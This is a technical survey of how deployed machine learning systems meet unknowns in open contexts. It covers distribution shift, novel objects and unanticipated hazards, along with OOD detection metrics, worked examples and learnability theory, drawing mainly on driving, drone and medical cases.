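# Distinguishing kinds of unknowns in open-context machine learning: distribution shift, novel objects and unanticipated hazards

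## What a deployed learning system can meet that its designers did not foresee

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers gather inputs such as photographs, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. They then test the model on examples they held back and deploy it if it does well. Some models work in settings that hardly vary, while others, such as those in driverless cars or delivery drones, work in an open context, meaning a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in full at design time. An unknown is anything such a system meets that neither its training data nor its design provided for.

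A standard classifier returns one of its known labels for every input, however odd. Its confidence score is little help, because classifiers are often confidently wrong on data unlike their training data (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*). Engineers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a rule that scores each input and flags those that seem not to come from the training distribution, the mix of inputs and labels from which the training examples were drawn. Detectors differ a good deal in what they can catch.

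### The closed-world assumption

Testing on held-back examples predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble those examples. This condition is usually called the closed-world assumption. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as the assumption that training, testing and run-time data are all independent draws from one distribution. The probability p(x, y) of meeting input x with correct label y must therefore be the same in use as in training. If it is, 90% accuracy in the test means roughly 90% in use. Sinha and colleagues call the assumption "often unrealistic".

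A narrower version concerns only classes. The closed set assumption is that no classes exist beyond those the model was trained on, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates with a model trained on cats and dogs. Such a model will label a fox "cat" or "dog". *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same error with a new disease in medical images and a new species in wildlife photographs, each of which the system assigns to a class it already has. Adding a fox class helps with foxes but doesn't solve the general problem, because the set of unknown classes has no bound.

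In an open context, the assumption breaks for ordinary reasons. Hodge and colleagues list heavier fog than the designers planned for, a sensor mounting that wears and starts to vibrate, one program that uses Celsius while another uses Fahrenheit, and an owner who imports a car built for American roads into Britain. Sometimes the training data has a gap from the start because the missing examples were too dangerous or expensive to collect. Sometimes other people create the gap on purpose. Holder and colleagues cite opponents who exploited a cyclic pattern of play against strong Go programs.

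### Four nested spaces

A training set can leave out much of what a deployed system will meet. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a conference talk by an AI researcher at Oregon State University, describes an early project to classify stream insects. Biologists use the mix of species in a stream to work out what pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or similar groups), and the team's classifier, trained on these specimens, reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and trash.

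Dietterich describes four nested spaces. The innermost is the task, the problem space the system needs to do its job, which includes specimens from the 54 taxa. The modelled universe around it holds everything the system's features or vocabulary can represent. For instance, a vision model with broad earlier training would have features for a leaf, even though no insect label fits one. The known universe is wider and includes everything the designers know about, such as the many American species that entomologists can name but the classifier never learned. The outermost space is the possible universe, which is presumably unbounded. It also includes things the designers don't know about, such as COVID-19 for a chest X-ray system completed in 2018.

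In a narrow system the two inner spaces coincide. A model trained on 54 taxa learns features that separate those 54 and little else, so it may be unable to represent what makes a new taxon different. In Dietterich's account, foundation models, which learn from very large and varied data, bring the modelled universe close to the known one, though the knowledge they pick up may be unreliable. A Onewheel, the single-wheeled electric board that has begun to appear in traffic, would still be new to such a model, but the model should have suitable features to tell it apart from familiar objects. Broader training helps much less with things that nobody had encountered when the data were collected.

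The rings are finer than the older division in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), which separates "known unknowns", the uncertain matters a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns. For practical work, the ring between the modelled and the known universe deserves the most attention, because it contains things that are missing from the model but already known to someone on the design team or someone they could ask.

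### The operational design domain and the training data

Designers usually state the conditions under which a system should work. These conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD), a term that comes from driving. Guidance from the University of York uses the definition in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. That definition covers restrictions such as environment, geography and time of day. The guidance also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver.

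An ODD can be concrete. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway application in which experts limited the images of a part to a range of brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most 5 millimetres. The list for cars is longer and is now a matter of regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley.

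In the York review, Hodge and colleagues distinguish being outside the ODD from being outside the training data. They draw the whole world as a region W, which contains the ODD, C. C contains M, the part that the model has learned. M has holes, labelled B, where the model goes wrong because of its structure or its training. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market.

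| Where the sign falls | Example | Inside the ODD? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese traffic sign | No | The car is outside the conditions its makers stated |
| In C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in few training images | Yes | Too little data |
| In B, a hole within M | A sign the model failed to learn under the chosen training settings | Yes | A fault of training or of the model |

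All three signs can lead to the same wrong answer on the road, but the remedies differ. Keeping the car in Europe solves the first problem. The second requires more pictures of the rare sign, and the third requires a change to the training itself, because more data may not help.

In practice, a model can learn from data outside the ODD, a case the map leaves out. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 training images for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. Their ODD included a cone of permitted positions and angles on the approach, and 7,868 of the images, about 64%, lay inside it. They removed the rest before training. If they had kept them, a detector that compares images with the training set would have been unlikely to flag a view from well off the approach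 path, but a check of the aircraft's position would have caught it.

The same team then measured how far such checks overlap. The runway model made errors on about 20% of 2,212 test images. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD, another compared brightness and similar properties of each image with those of the training images, and a third checked the model's internal values for signs of failure. Alone, each monitor caught errors on 4.0% to 4.6% of all test images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, about half of the model's errors. The total would have been 4.6% with complete overlap and 12.7% with none, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. However, together they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all test images, which is about 39% of the images the model had got right. These monitors were simple, and better ones might reject fewer correct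 answers.

Sinha and colleagues observe that there is no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) reserves the term for inputs whose label is none of the known classes, which excludes a familiar object in thick fog. Usage also differs for the holes labelled B. The York review counts them as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues call such cases in-distribution errors, with "in-distribution" meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The second usage is stricter, and it is more useful here because it makes clear that even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of the model's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly note that a model may do poorly on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions match exactly.

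### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input a single score. One of the simplest scores Dietterich describes is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example, with a larger distance meaning a stranger input. The engineer picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. Other detectors give normal inputs the high scores. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) follows that convention and rejects inputs that score below the threshold.

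A detector can miss an unknown by accepting it, or raise a false alarm by flagging a normal input. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For the stream insects, Dietterich reports a simple estimate from 2011 that put the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the two error rates match, at 20%. At that threshold, the detector would have accepted one in five novel specimens as known taxa and flagged one in five known specimens. He judged the classifier unusable until this problem was addressed.

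Researchers mostly summarise a detector's performance with two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random unknown as stranger than a random normal input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and the measure does not depend on a threshold. FPR95 is the share of unknowns that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

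Suppose a detector that gives high scores to strange inputs is run on twenty normal inputs and five unknowns. Nineteen of the normal inputs score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, and the twentieth, an odd one, scores 60. The unknowns score 15, 45, 50, 70 and 80.

- For AUROC, compare every unknown with every normal input, which makes 100 pairs. The unknown at 15 beats 7 normal inputs, those at 45 and 50 beat 19 each, and those at 70 and 80 beat all 20. That is 85 wins in 100, so AUROC is 0.85.
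- For FPR95, put the threshold at 40. The detector accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts one unknown of the five, the one at 15, so FPR95 is 20%.

"Positive" here means normal, so a false positive is an unknown that the detector accepts as normal, not a false alarm as in everyday use. At the 95% setting, the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, so if it checked ten ordinary images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

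This way of counting goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse measure, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of unknowns and then counts the share of normal inputs flagged. In the example above, catching 95% of the five unknowns means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop below 15. Thirteen of the twenty normal inputs then score above it, and "FPR95" for the same scores becomes 65%.

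Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch, without saying so, between treating normal inputs as positives and treating out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as positives. They proposed calling the first measure FPR95-ID and the second FPR95-OOD. The difference matters most to people writing specifications. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to require a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate instead of "a robust OOD detector". Such a requirement is ambiguous unless developers also state which inputs count as positive.

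### Three kinds of unknown and the order of the work

The unknowns fall into three broad kinds. Distribution shift is a change between training and use in how often inputs or labels occur, or in the relation between them. For example, a drone might fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A novel object is an object that belongs to no class the model was trained on, such as the Onewheel. An unanticipated hazard is a condition that is likely to lead to harm but is missing from the designers' hazard analysis. Such a hazard can exist even when no single input looks strange.

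It is safer to sort the unknowns into kinds, study the domain to list the likely ones, and then choose a detector for each kind, because a team that picks its detector first is protected only against whatever that detector happens to catch. After choosing the detectors, the team sets thresholds and runs tests. Once the system is in use, the team responds to alarms and revises the list.

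## How to tell the kinds of unknown apart

Distribution shift, novel objects and unanticipated hazards are broad categories, and an odd case in a driving log isn't labelled with one. Five questions, asked in order, will classify most cases, whether they come from a log or an engineer imagined them.

1. Is one of the known classes the right label? If none fits, the case is a novel object.
2. If a label fits, what has changed? It may be how often such inputs occur (covariate shift), how often each class occurs (label shift), or which label is right for a given input (concept shift). If everything in the scene is familiar and only the combination or the place is new, the case is contextual novelty.
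3. Where does the change show? One input may be enough to reveal it, or it may take hundreds. Sometimes it shows only in how the system and its surroundings behave over time, which points to changed dynamics.
4. Is someone causing it on purpose? An opponent can adapt to whatever defence the team adds, and the weather can't.
5. Could it lead to harm that the hazard analysis doesn't list? If so, it is an unanticipated hazard, whatever the other answers were.

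More than one answer can apply to a case, so the questions about intent and harm are still worth asking when an earlier answer seems to settle the matter. For example, fog is covariate shift for a model trained in clear weather, but it may also lead to a kind of collision that nobody considered.

### Whether a known label fits

A novel object's correct label lies outside Y, the set of labels the model learned. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) test for this by scoring a new input by its distance from the nearest known class and treating it as novel if the score reaches a threshold. In their account, novelty is relative to the observer, so an object can be new to one system and familiar to another.

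Whether an input has a right answer also depends on the list of labels. A dog of a breed absent from the training data has a right answer if the classifier uses the single label "dog" for all breeds, but not if it has a label only for each breed in the training data. Engineers should therefore use the written class definitions to decide whether an object has a label, however strange it looks. A team that included a class called "other road user" has a label for the Onewheel rider, though the model may still fail to apply it.

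*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) separates two situations in which no label fits. In the first, the input is irrelevant to the classifier's purpose, as when someone points a dog-breed app at a sofa. In the second, the input is one the classifier's makers would like it to cover, as when someone photographs a rare insect that an insect classifier has no label for. The insect is probably harder to detect as unknown because it resembles the known classes. The team can discard the picture of the sofa but should keep the picture of the insect for the next round of training.

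### What has changed in the probabilities

When a label does fit, the next step is to check whether and how p(x, y) has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in this joint probability. It can be written as p(x) times p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for a given x, or as p(y) times p(x|y), where p(x|y) describes what members of class y look like. The three shifts differ in which of these factors changes.

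- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same, as with the drone that flies at night.
- In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes rarer, say, but the patients who have it produce the same X-rays as before.
- In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x), in the version that Hodge and colleagues use, stays the same. If doctors lower the reading that counts as high blood pressure, some readings get a new right label.

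Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong even though the inputs within each class look the same as in training. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from ill patients and 10% of those from healthy ones, and half of the patients in the training data were ill. Of the training patients with the shadow, 89% were ill. Now a clinic uses the model on a population in which only 5% are ill. The shadow is as common among the ill and among the healthy as before, but only 30% of patients who have it are ill. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that, in general, p(y|x) can change under label shift. If the clinic knows the new proportion of ill patients, it can correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule. Concept shift has no similarly simple correction, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown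 way.

A deployed system usually sees inputs without their labels, which limits how well anyone can tell the kinds of shift apart. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that labelled training data and unlabelled data from use are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the X-ray example, the share of images with the shadow falls from 45% in training to 13.5% in the clinic. Under label shift, this means that 5% of the clinic's patients are ill. Under covariate shift, patients with the shadow are still ill 89% of the time and those without it 18% of the time, as in training, so about 28% of the clinic's patients are ill. Doctors cannot tell which figure is right from more unlabelled X-rays, but they could find out by diagnosing a few dozen patients who have the shadow, since 30% of them would be ill under label shift and 89%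 under covariate shift. Knowing the cause of the change also helps, and Tasche describes causal reasoning as a popular way to choose between the two assumptions.

Some changes meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. Each clear picture of a traffic sign has only one possible label, so if stop signs become more common, p(x) and p(y) change while p(y|x) and p(x|y) stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring that p(x|y) also change in covariate shift. The increase in stop signs is then only label shift, while nightfall counts as covariate shift because it changes how every sign looks.

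The term "label shift" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses it as another name for semantic shift, which there mostly means the arrival of new classes. Hodge and colleagues give the formula above but illustrate it with a diagram in which a third class appears. A class absent from training has no earlier p(x|y) that could stay the same, so "novel objects" is a clearer name for its members.

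Knowing the cause of a shift doesn't always tell you which kind it is. Weather usually produces covariate shift, and so does a sensor fault such as a blurred lens, as long as the correct label for each blurred image stays the same. But Hodge and colleagues list sampling bias as a cause of both covariate shift, when the training data has too few examples of some conditions, and what they call semantic shift, when it has too few examples of some labels, or none. A change in a robot's job can have a similar effect. In their example, a hospital's cleaning robot and delivery robot encounter different things in the same corridors.

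The mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, given as an example of covariate shift, seems to be concept shift instead. A reading of 30 means a hot day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit, so the right label for the same number has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* supports this classification, pointing out that a simple linear transformation of all the inputs can cause concept shift. The difference matters because a team that assumes covariate shift will trust the old labels, which are now wrong.

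### Familiar things in unfamiliar settings

Liu and colleagues formally define novelty as contextual when the system already knows both the thing x and the setting Q, but the probability P(x|Q) of meeting x in Q is very low. Their example is a deer in a crowded city street. The deer is surprising only because of where it is, whereas a tiger would be novel anywhere to a system that had never seen one. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, mention a similar case, the "collective anomaly", in which known objects appear in a quantity that the training data never contained. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) adds the example of people on a billboard, whom a model may correctly recognise as people although no one is physically there.

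Whether a strange setting causes trouble depends on the model. According to Schmidt and colleagues, a model that relies on location will treat a known object in an odd place much like an unknown object, while a model that ignores location will be unaffected. This applies only to recognition. A planner that predicts pedestrian-like movement for everything on a city pavement could still mispredict the path of a deer that the camera model labelled correctly. Engineers should therefore check how a strange setting affects each component separately.

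### One input, many inputs, or behaviour over time

A person looking at the picture of the sofa can see at once that it doesn't belong in a dog-breed app. When an outdoor surveillance camera ages, the change is harder to see because each image is only slightly worse than the one before. Techapanurak and Okatani argue that in such a case a monitor can and should judge many recent inputs together. The operator then wants to know whether the model is still accurate on recent images, and the oddness of any one image matters little. Label shift is the extreme case, because each X-ray in the clinic looks ordinary and only a count over many patients can reveal the change.

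A change in dynamics may not show in any image. A controller relies on an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that the system will reach state s′ if it takes action a in state s. Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in what the system observes, such as nightfall, from changes in these probabilities, such as a different friction between tyre and road. They call the second kind semantic shift too, although it involves no new class. If a car has a flat tyre, its camera still records an ordinary road and its controller issues an ordinary steering command, but the car doesn't go where the controller predicted. To detect this, a monitor has to compare predicted and actual movement over several moments.

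### Deliberate manipulation

The best-studied form of manipulation is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as x′ = x + δ, where δ is no larger than a small bound ε but the model labels x′ differently from x. A person would notice no difference, so the correct label stays the same. For this reason, Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, along with changes of style.

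Karunanayake and colleagues do likewise, but they set these inputs apart because of the malicious intent behind them. This intent matters in practice because an attacker can search for inputs that a new detector accepts, whereas fog doesn't thicken in response to a fog detector. The attacker may also target the detector instead of the classifier, so that the detector accepts an unknown or rejects normal inputs.

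Manipulation can involve more than tiny alterations. A fraudster may disguise a familiar type of transaction or invent a new one, and the new type is both a novel class and an attack, so it is best to record intent alongside the other answers. The same survey uses the term "natural adversarial example" for a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Nobody had arranged the trailer to deceive the car, so the case is not manipulation, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that the remedy is a defence against attackers.

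### Harm that nobody listed

Whether something counts as an unanticipated hazard depends on what engineers wrote in the hazard analysis, not on p(x, y). Many unknowns are harmless. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Unanticipated hazards fall in the unknown, hazardous area. The standard's goal is to shrink both hazardous areas and enlarge the known, harmless one.

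Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, gives an example in which the data may contain nothing new. A driverless car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car calculates that it stayed at least two metres away and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss and suggests using causal models to find such events, but he offers the idea as a thesis proposal and reports no test of it.

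### Six cases

The table puts six cases from road driving through the questions. None involves an opponent, so it omits the question about intent.

| Case | Does a known label fit? | What has changed | Where it shows | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Onewheel rider in traffic | No, unless the list has a broad class that includes it | A new class has appeared | One image | Novel object |
| Fog, for a model trained in clear weather | Yes | p(x) | One image if the fog is thick, many if it is thin | Covariate shift |
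| A deer in a crowded city street | Yes | The setting in which the deer appears | One image, if it takes in the whole scene | Contextual novelty |
| A flat tyre | Yes, the road looks normal | The car's response to commands | Movement over several moments | Changed dynamics |
| Lost cargo on a foggy road | No, if the model has no class for it | p(x), and a new class has appeared | One image | Novel object and covariate shift |
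| A pedestrian who jumps clear of the car | Yes | Nothing need have changed | Movement of the car and the pedestrian | Unanticipated hazard, if the analysis missed it |

The answer to the question about harm can change the last column for any of the first five. Any competent list of hazards for a car includes a flat tyre, so that is usually an anticipated hazard. The Onewheel rider may be an unanticipated hazard if the analysts assumed that everyone standing upright in the road moves at walking pace.

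When an unknown belongs to two kinds, as the lost cargo does, the engineer should write down both and plan a detector and a response for each. Schmidt and colleagues tested this combination by adding artificial fog to Lost & Found, a public collection of road images with obstacles. They used two models to detect the obstacles and a separate detector to check whether the image as a whole differed from the training data. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate of one model, U3HS, rose from 26% in clear images to 45% in the lightest fog, while that of the other, Prior2Former, stayed between 15% and 18% at every level of fog. The whole-image detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the thickest fog but only 0.61 in the lightest, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

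Light fog could therefore make one of the obstacle detectors much less reliable, with little warning from the fog detector. The same paper calls light fog a minor problem because it barely affects how well the models label ordinary road scenes. That is reasonable for fog alone, but not when U3HS has to detect cargo on the road. When a case involves two kinds of unknown, the team should test each detector with the other kind present, as this experiment did. If the planned responses conflict, the car should follow the more cautious one.

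### What the published schemes leave out

None of the best-known schemes covers all five questions, mostly because they have narrower purposes. Yang and colleagues divide everything into covariate and semantic shift because they expect a model to cope with a change of appearance but decline to answer when it meets a new class. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject anything that departs from its training data. They leave contextual and collective anomalies to other surveys, and their scheme has no obvious place for a flat tyre or a change in the proportions of known classes.

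In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) object to defining out-of-distribution data only as data from a different distribution. They argue that the term is so loose that people may believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. They propose four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. These should help researchers state what a benchmark covers. But all four are kinds of data, so they don't cover a hazard like the jumping pedestrian, where the data may be normal.

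*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) arranges unusual driving situations by how complex they are to detect, from faulty pixels through changes of domain, single objects and whole scenes to scenarios that unfold over a series of images. These levels roughly correspond to where the change appears. Schmidt and colleagues criticize such schemes for relying on examples that people find difficult and ignoring what a given model has learned. They point to one that treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They instead call a case unusual if its probability under the training data is close to zero, so fog stops being unusual once the training data includes it. The drawback is that they set aside risks that depend on more than one image, such as the chance that a child will run out from behind a parked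 car.

Madala and Do ask whether something is unknown to a single model, to the whole vehicle or to its engineers. A model that reads traffic signs can't recognize pedestrians, but pedestrians are not unknown to the vehicle if another of its models detects them. Conversely, if its software gives the camera priority, the vehicle may ignore a pedestrian whom its laser scanner has detected. For the engineers, Madala and Do imagine a collision with someone in a reflective costume, a case nobody on the team had thought of. Their question is useful alongside the one about labels, which can have different answers for the model and for the vehicle. But it doesn't identify what has changed in the data, so it gives little help in choosing a detector.

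Dietterich splits novel hazards into perception failures and control failures. The first group contains novel objects, novel imaging conditions and insufficient sensors, and the second contains near misses and collisions. His scheme is the only one of these that starts from harm, and it can include hazards that don't show up in any image. It has no separate category for label shift, concept shift or manipulation. The two groups also describe different stages of an accident, since a novel object that the camera misses can cause a near miss.

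### Whether the kinds overlap too much

A sceptic could object that the kinds of unknown overlap too often to be worth sorting, and there is support for this in the literature. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) observes that the arrival of a novel class is itself a distribution shift, and that in real settings other shifts are probably happening too. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) also counts new classes in a data stream as drift, though as a subtler form that is harder to notice when the new class makes up as little as 5% of the data. And if unlabelled data can't separate covariate shift from label shift, a monitor without labels can't fully sort the unknowns.

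The best test of whether the kinds matter would be to run one system on several of them and compare its performance. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) did this with images from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The system combined several signals of novelty to estimate which of five types, if any, an image contained: a new species, a new activity, a new combination of known species, a new combination of known activities, or a new environment such as night or snow.

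Its AUROC for spotting novel images was 1.00 at night, 0.96 for new combinations of species, 0.83 for new species, 0.71 for new activities and 0.56 in fog. For new combinations of activities it was 0.00, meaning the system rated practically all of these images as more normal than the normal ones. It never raised an alarm in that trial. The average over all eight conditions is about 0.7, so this failure would not have been visible from the average alone. The results also don't show that a program could sort cases in which several kinds of novelty occur together, because each image belonged to exactly one type and each trial contained only one type of novelty.

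Because the kinds overlap, a case can have more than one label, as the lost cargo does. The questions that separate them are still worth asking, because the answers lead to different work, but only while an answer could change a decision. A team that would use the same monitor and the same response for covariate shift and label shift doesn't need to settle which one describes more frequent stop signs. The clinic does need to know which shift it has, because its estimate of how many patients are ill depends on the answer.

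## Why no single detector catches every kind of unknown

The kind of unknown matters most when a team chooses its detectors. A score that separates normal inputs from some unknowns will fail on others, so even the detector with the best published results won't catch every kind. Part of the reason is mathematical, and experiments on photographs, medical tissue and computer code show the same pattern.

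### The best test depends on the unknowns

Let p_in(x) be the density of normal inputs at x (how thickly they cluster there), and let p_out(x) be the density of unknowns. The best score for detecting unknowns is the likelihood ratio, p_out(x) / p_in(x), which is high where unknowns are common relative to normal inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer unknowns than one that flags inputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC (Zhang and Wischik, 2022, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*). Engineers can estimate p_in from the training data, but they usually have no sample of unknowns for estimating p_out. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about p_out, stated or not.

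Suppose each input is a single number and normal inputs follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector flags any x with |x| > 1.96, so it falsely flags 5% of normal inputs. We then test it on two groups of unknowns.

| Unknowns | Where they fall | Share flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | To the right of nearly all normal inputs | 98% | 0.995 |
| N(0, 0.5²) | Close to the middle of the normal inputs | 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000 | 0.30 |

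The detector almost never flags the second group. It rates these unknowns as more normal than the normal inputs, so its AUROC is below 0.5.

For the second group, the likelihood ratio is 2·exp(−1.5x²), which is highest at zero, so the best rule flags the inputs closest to zero. At the same 5% false alarm rate, this rule flags |x| < 0.063 and catches about 10% of the second group and practically none of the first. The two groups need nearly opposite rules, and even the best rule for the second group catches few of its members, because each value is ordinary on its own. Fifty of them together would be easy to catch because their spread is half what it should be, which is why some monitors test batches of inputs.

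The same thing happens with real images. Zhang and Wischik discuss a case in which a model learned the density of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers. Many researchers treated this as a paradox of deep learning. The usual explanation is that the house-number images have roughly the same average as the photographs but vary less, so they sit inside the photographs' distribution as the narrow bell curve sits inside the wide one. In high dimensions, an input can also have a high density even though no training example resembles it, because the density of a bell curve is greatest at its centre but almost no samples fall near there.

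### What common scores assume

Flagging inputs with low p_in(x) amounts to assuming that p_out is constant, meaning that unknowns are spread evenly over the input space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the low-density rule gives the best possible AUROC under this assumption. But unknowns that are spread evenly over pixel values generally aren't spread evenly over a network's internal features, so the rule can be ideal in one representation and poor in another.

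Zhang and Wischik work out the assumptions behind other scores. Some detectors flag inputs for which the classifier spreads its probability over many labels, as measured by the entropy H. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio test with p_out(x) proportional to e^H · p_in(x). This test assumes that unknowns look like normal inputs that are ambiguous to the classifier, so it will miss a sofa that a dog-breed app labels as a poodle with high confidence. Other detectors compare the training data with an outside collection of images, which assumes that future unknowns will resemble that collection. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real outside images work better than altered training images because they more closely resemble the unknowns in the usual tests. They leave open how to choose a collection that works for many kinds of unknown.

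*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2021 proof that any single score misses some distribution shifts. For example, x could be the angle at which a part leans on a production line. Normal parts lean left or right equally often, but a worn machine starts to produce parts that all lean right, by the usual amounts. A detector that scores |x| and flags 5% of normal parts will also flag 5% of these. The general proof uses the same idea. Whenever different inputs can share a score, the frequency of each input can change without changing the frequency of each score, so no threshold on that score can reveal the change.

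The proof shows that such unknowns exist for every score, but not that they will occur in practice. It also applies to several scores used together, as long as different inputs can produce the same list of scores, so adding scores can shrink the set of unknowns that go undetected but can't eliminate it.

A single score also loses information about the kind of unknown. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The detectors separated normal images well from altered photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits, but accuracy fell sharply when the scores were used to tell which of these groups an image belonged to. The team's alternative, DISC, adds noise to an image, removes it step by step with a generative model, and records several measures of the difference from the original along the way. DISC matched or beat existing detectors and could also classify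 the type of unknown.

### What learning theory proves

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a procedure could learn to detect every kind of unknown from normal examples alone. It uses the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies when more data is guaranteed to bring a learner close to the best achievable error. The paper considers a set of possible settings, each with its own normal inputs and unknowns. Detection is learnable in the paper's sense if one procedure, given more and more normal examples, approaches the lowest error possible with the detection rules available to it in every setting.

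Detection isn't learnable for any useful set of rules without restrictions on how normal inputs and unknowns are distributed, because the two can overlap. If both can take the value x, the best decision at x depends on how common unknowns are and how often they take that value, and normal examples contain no information about either.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for sets of rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. They also show that, without overlap, a large enough standard neural network makes detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the result is little help in practice. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

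They also give conditions under which detection is learnable. Suppose the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal inputs. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule is close to the best for the normal inputs and for every kind of unknown that might accompany them. The two bell curves in the earlier example do not meet this condition, because they need different rules for the same normal data.

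Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a less pessimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability. The original definition requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough in every possible world. Under the weaker definition, the procedure eventually succeeds in each world, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

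| What is known in advance | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Can anyone fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs and unknowns never overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the normal inputs also lie in a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the normal inputs also lie in a region of known size |
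| They never overlap, and the normal inputs have a density on a convex region | Yes | No |

The second row relies on a simple procedure. If every unknown is more than τ away from every possible normal input, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unknown. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the normal region.

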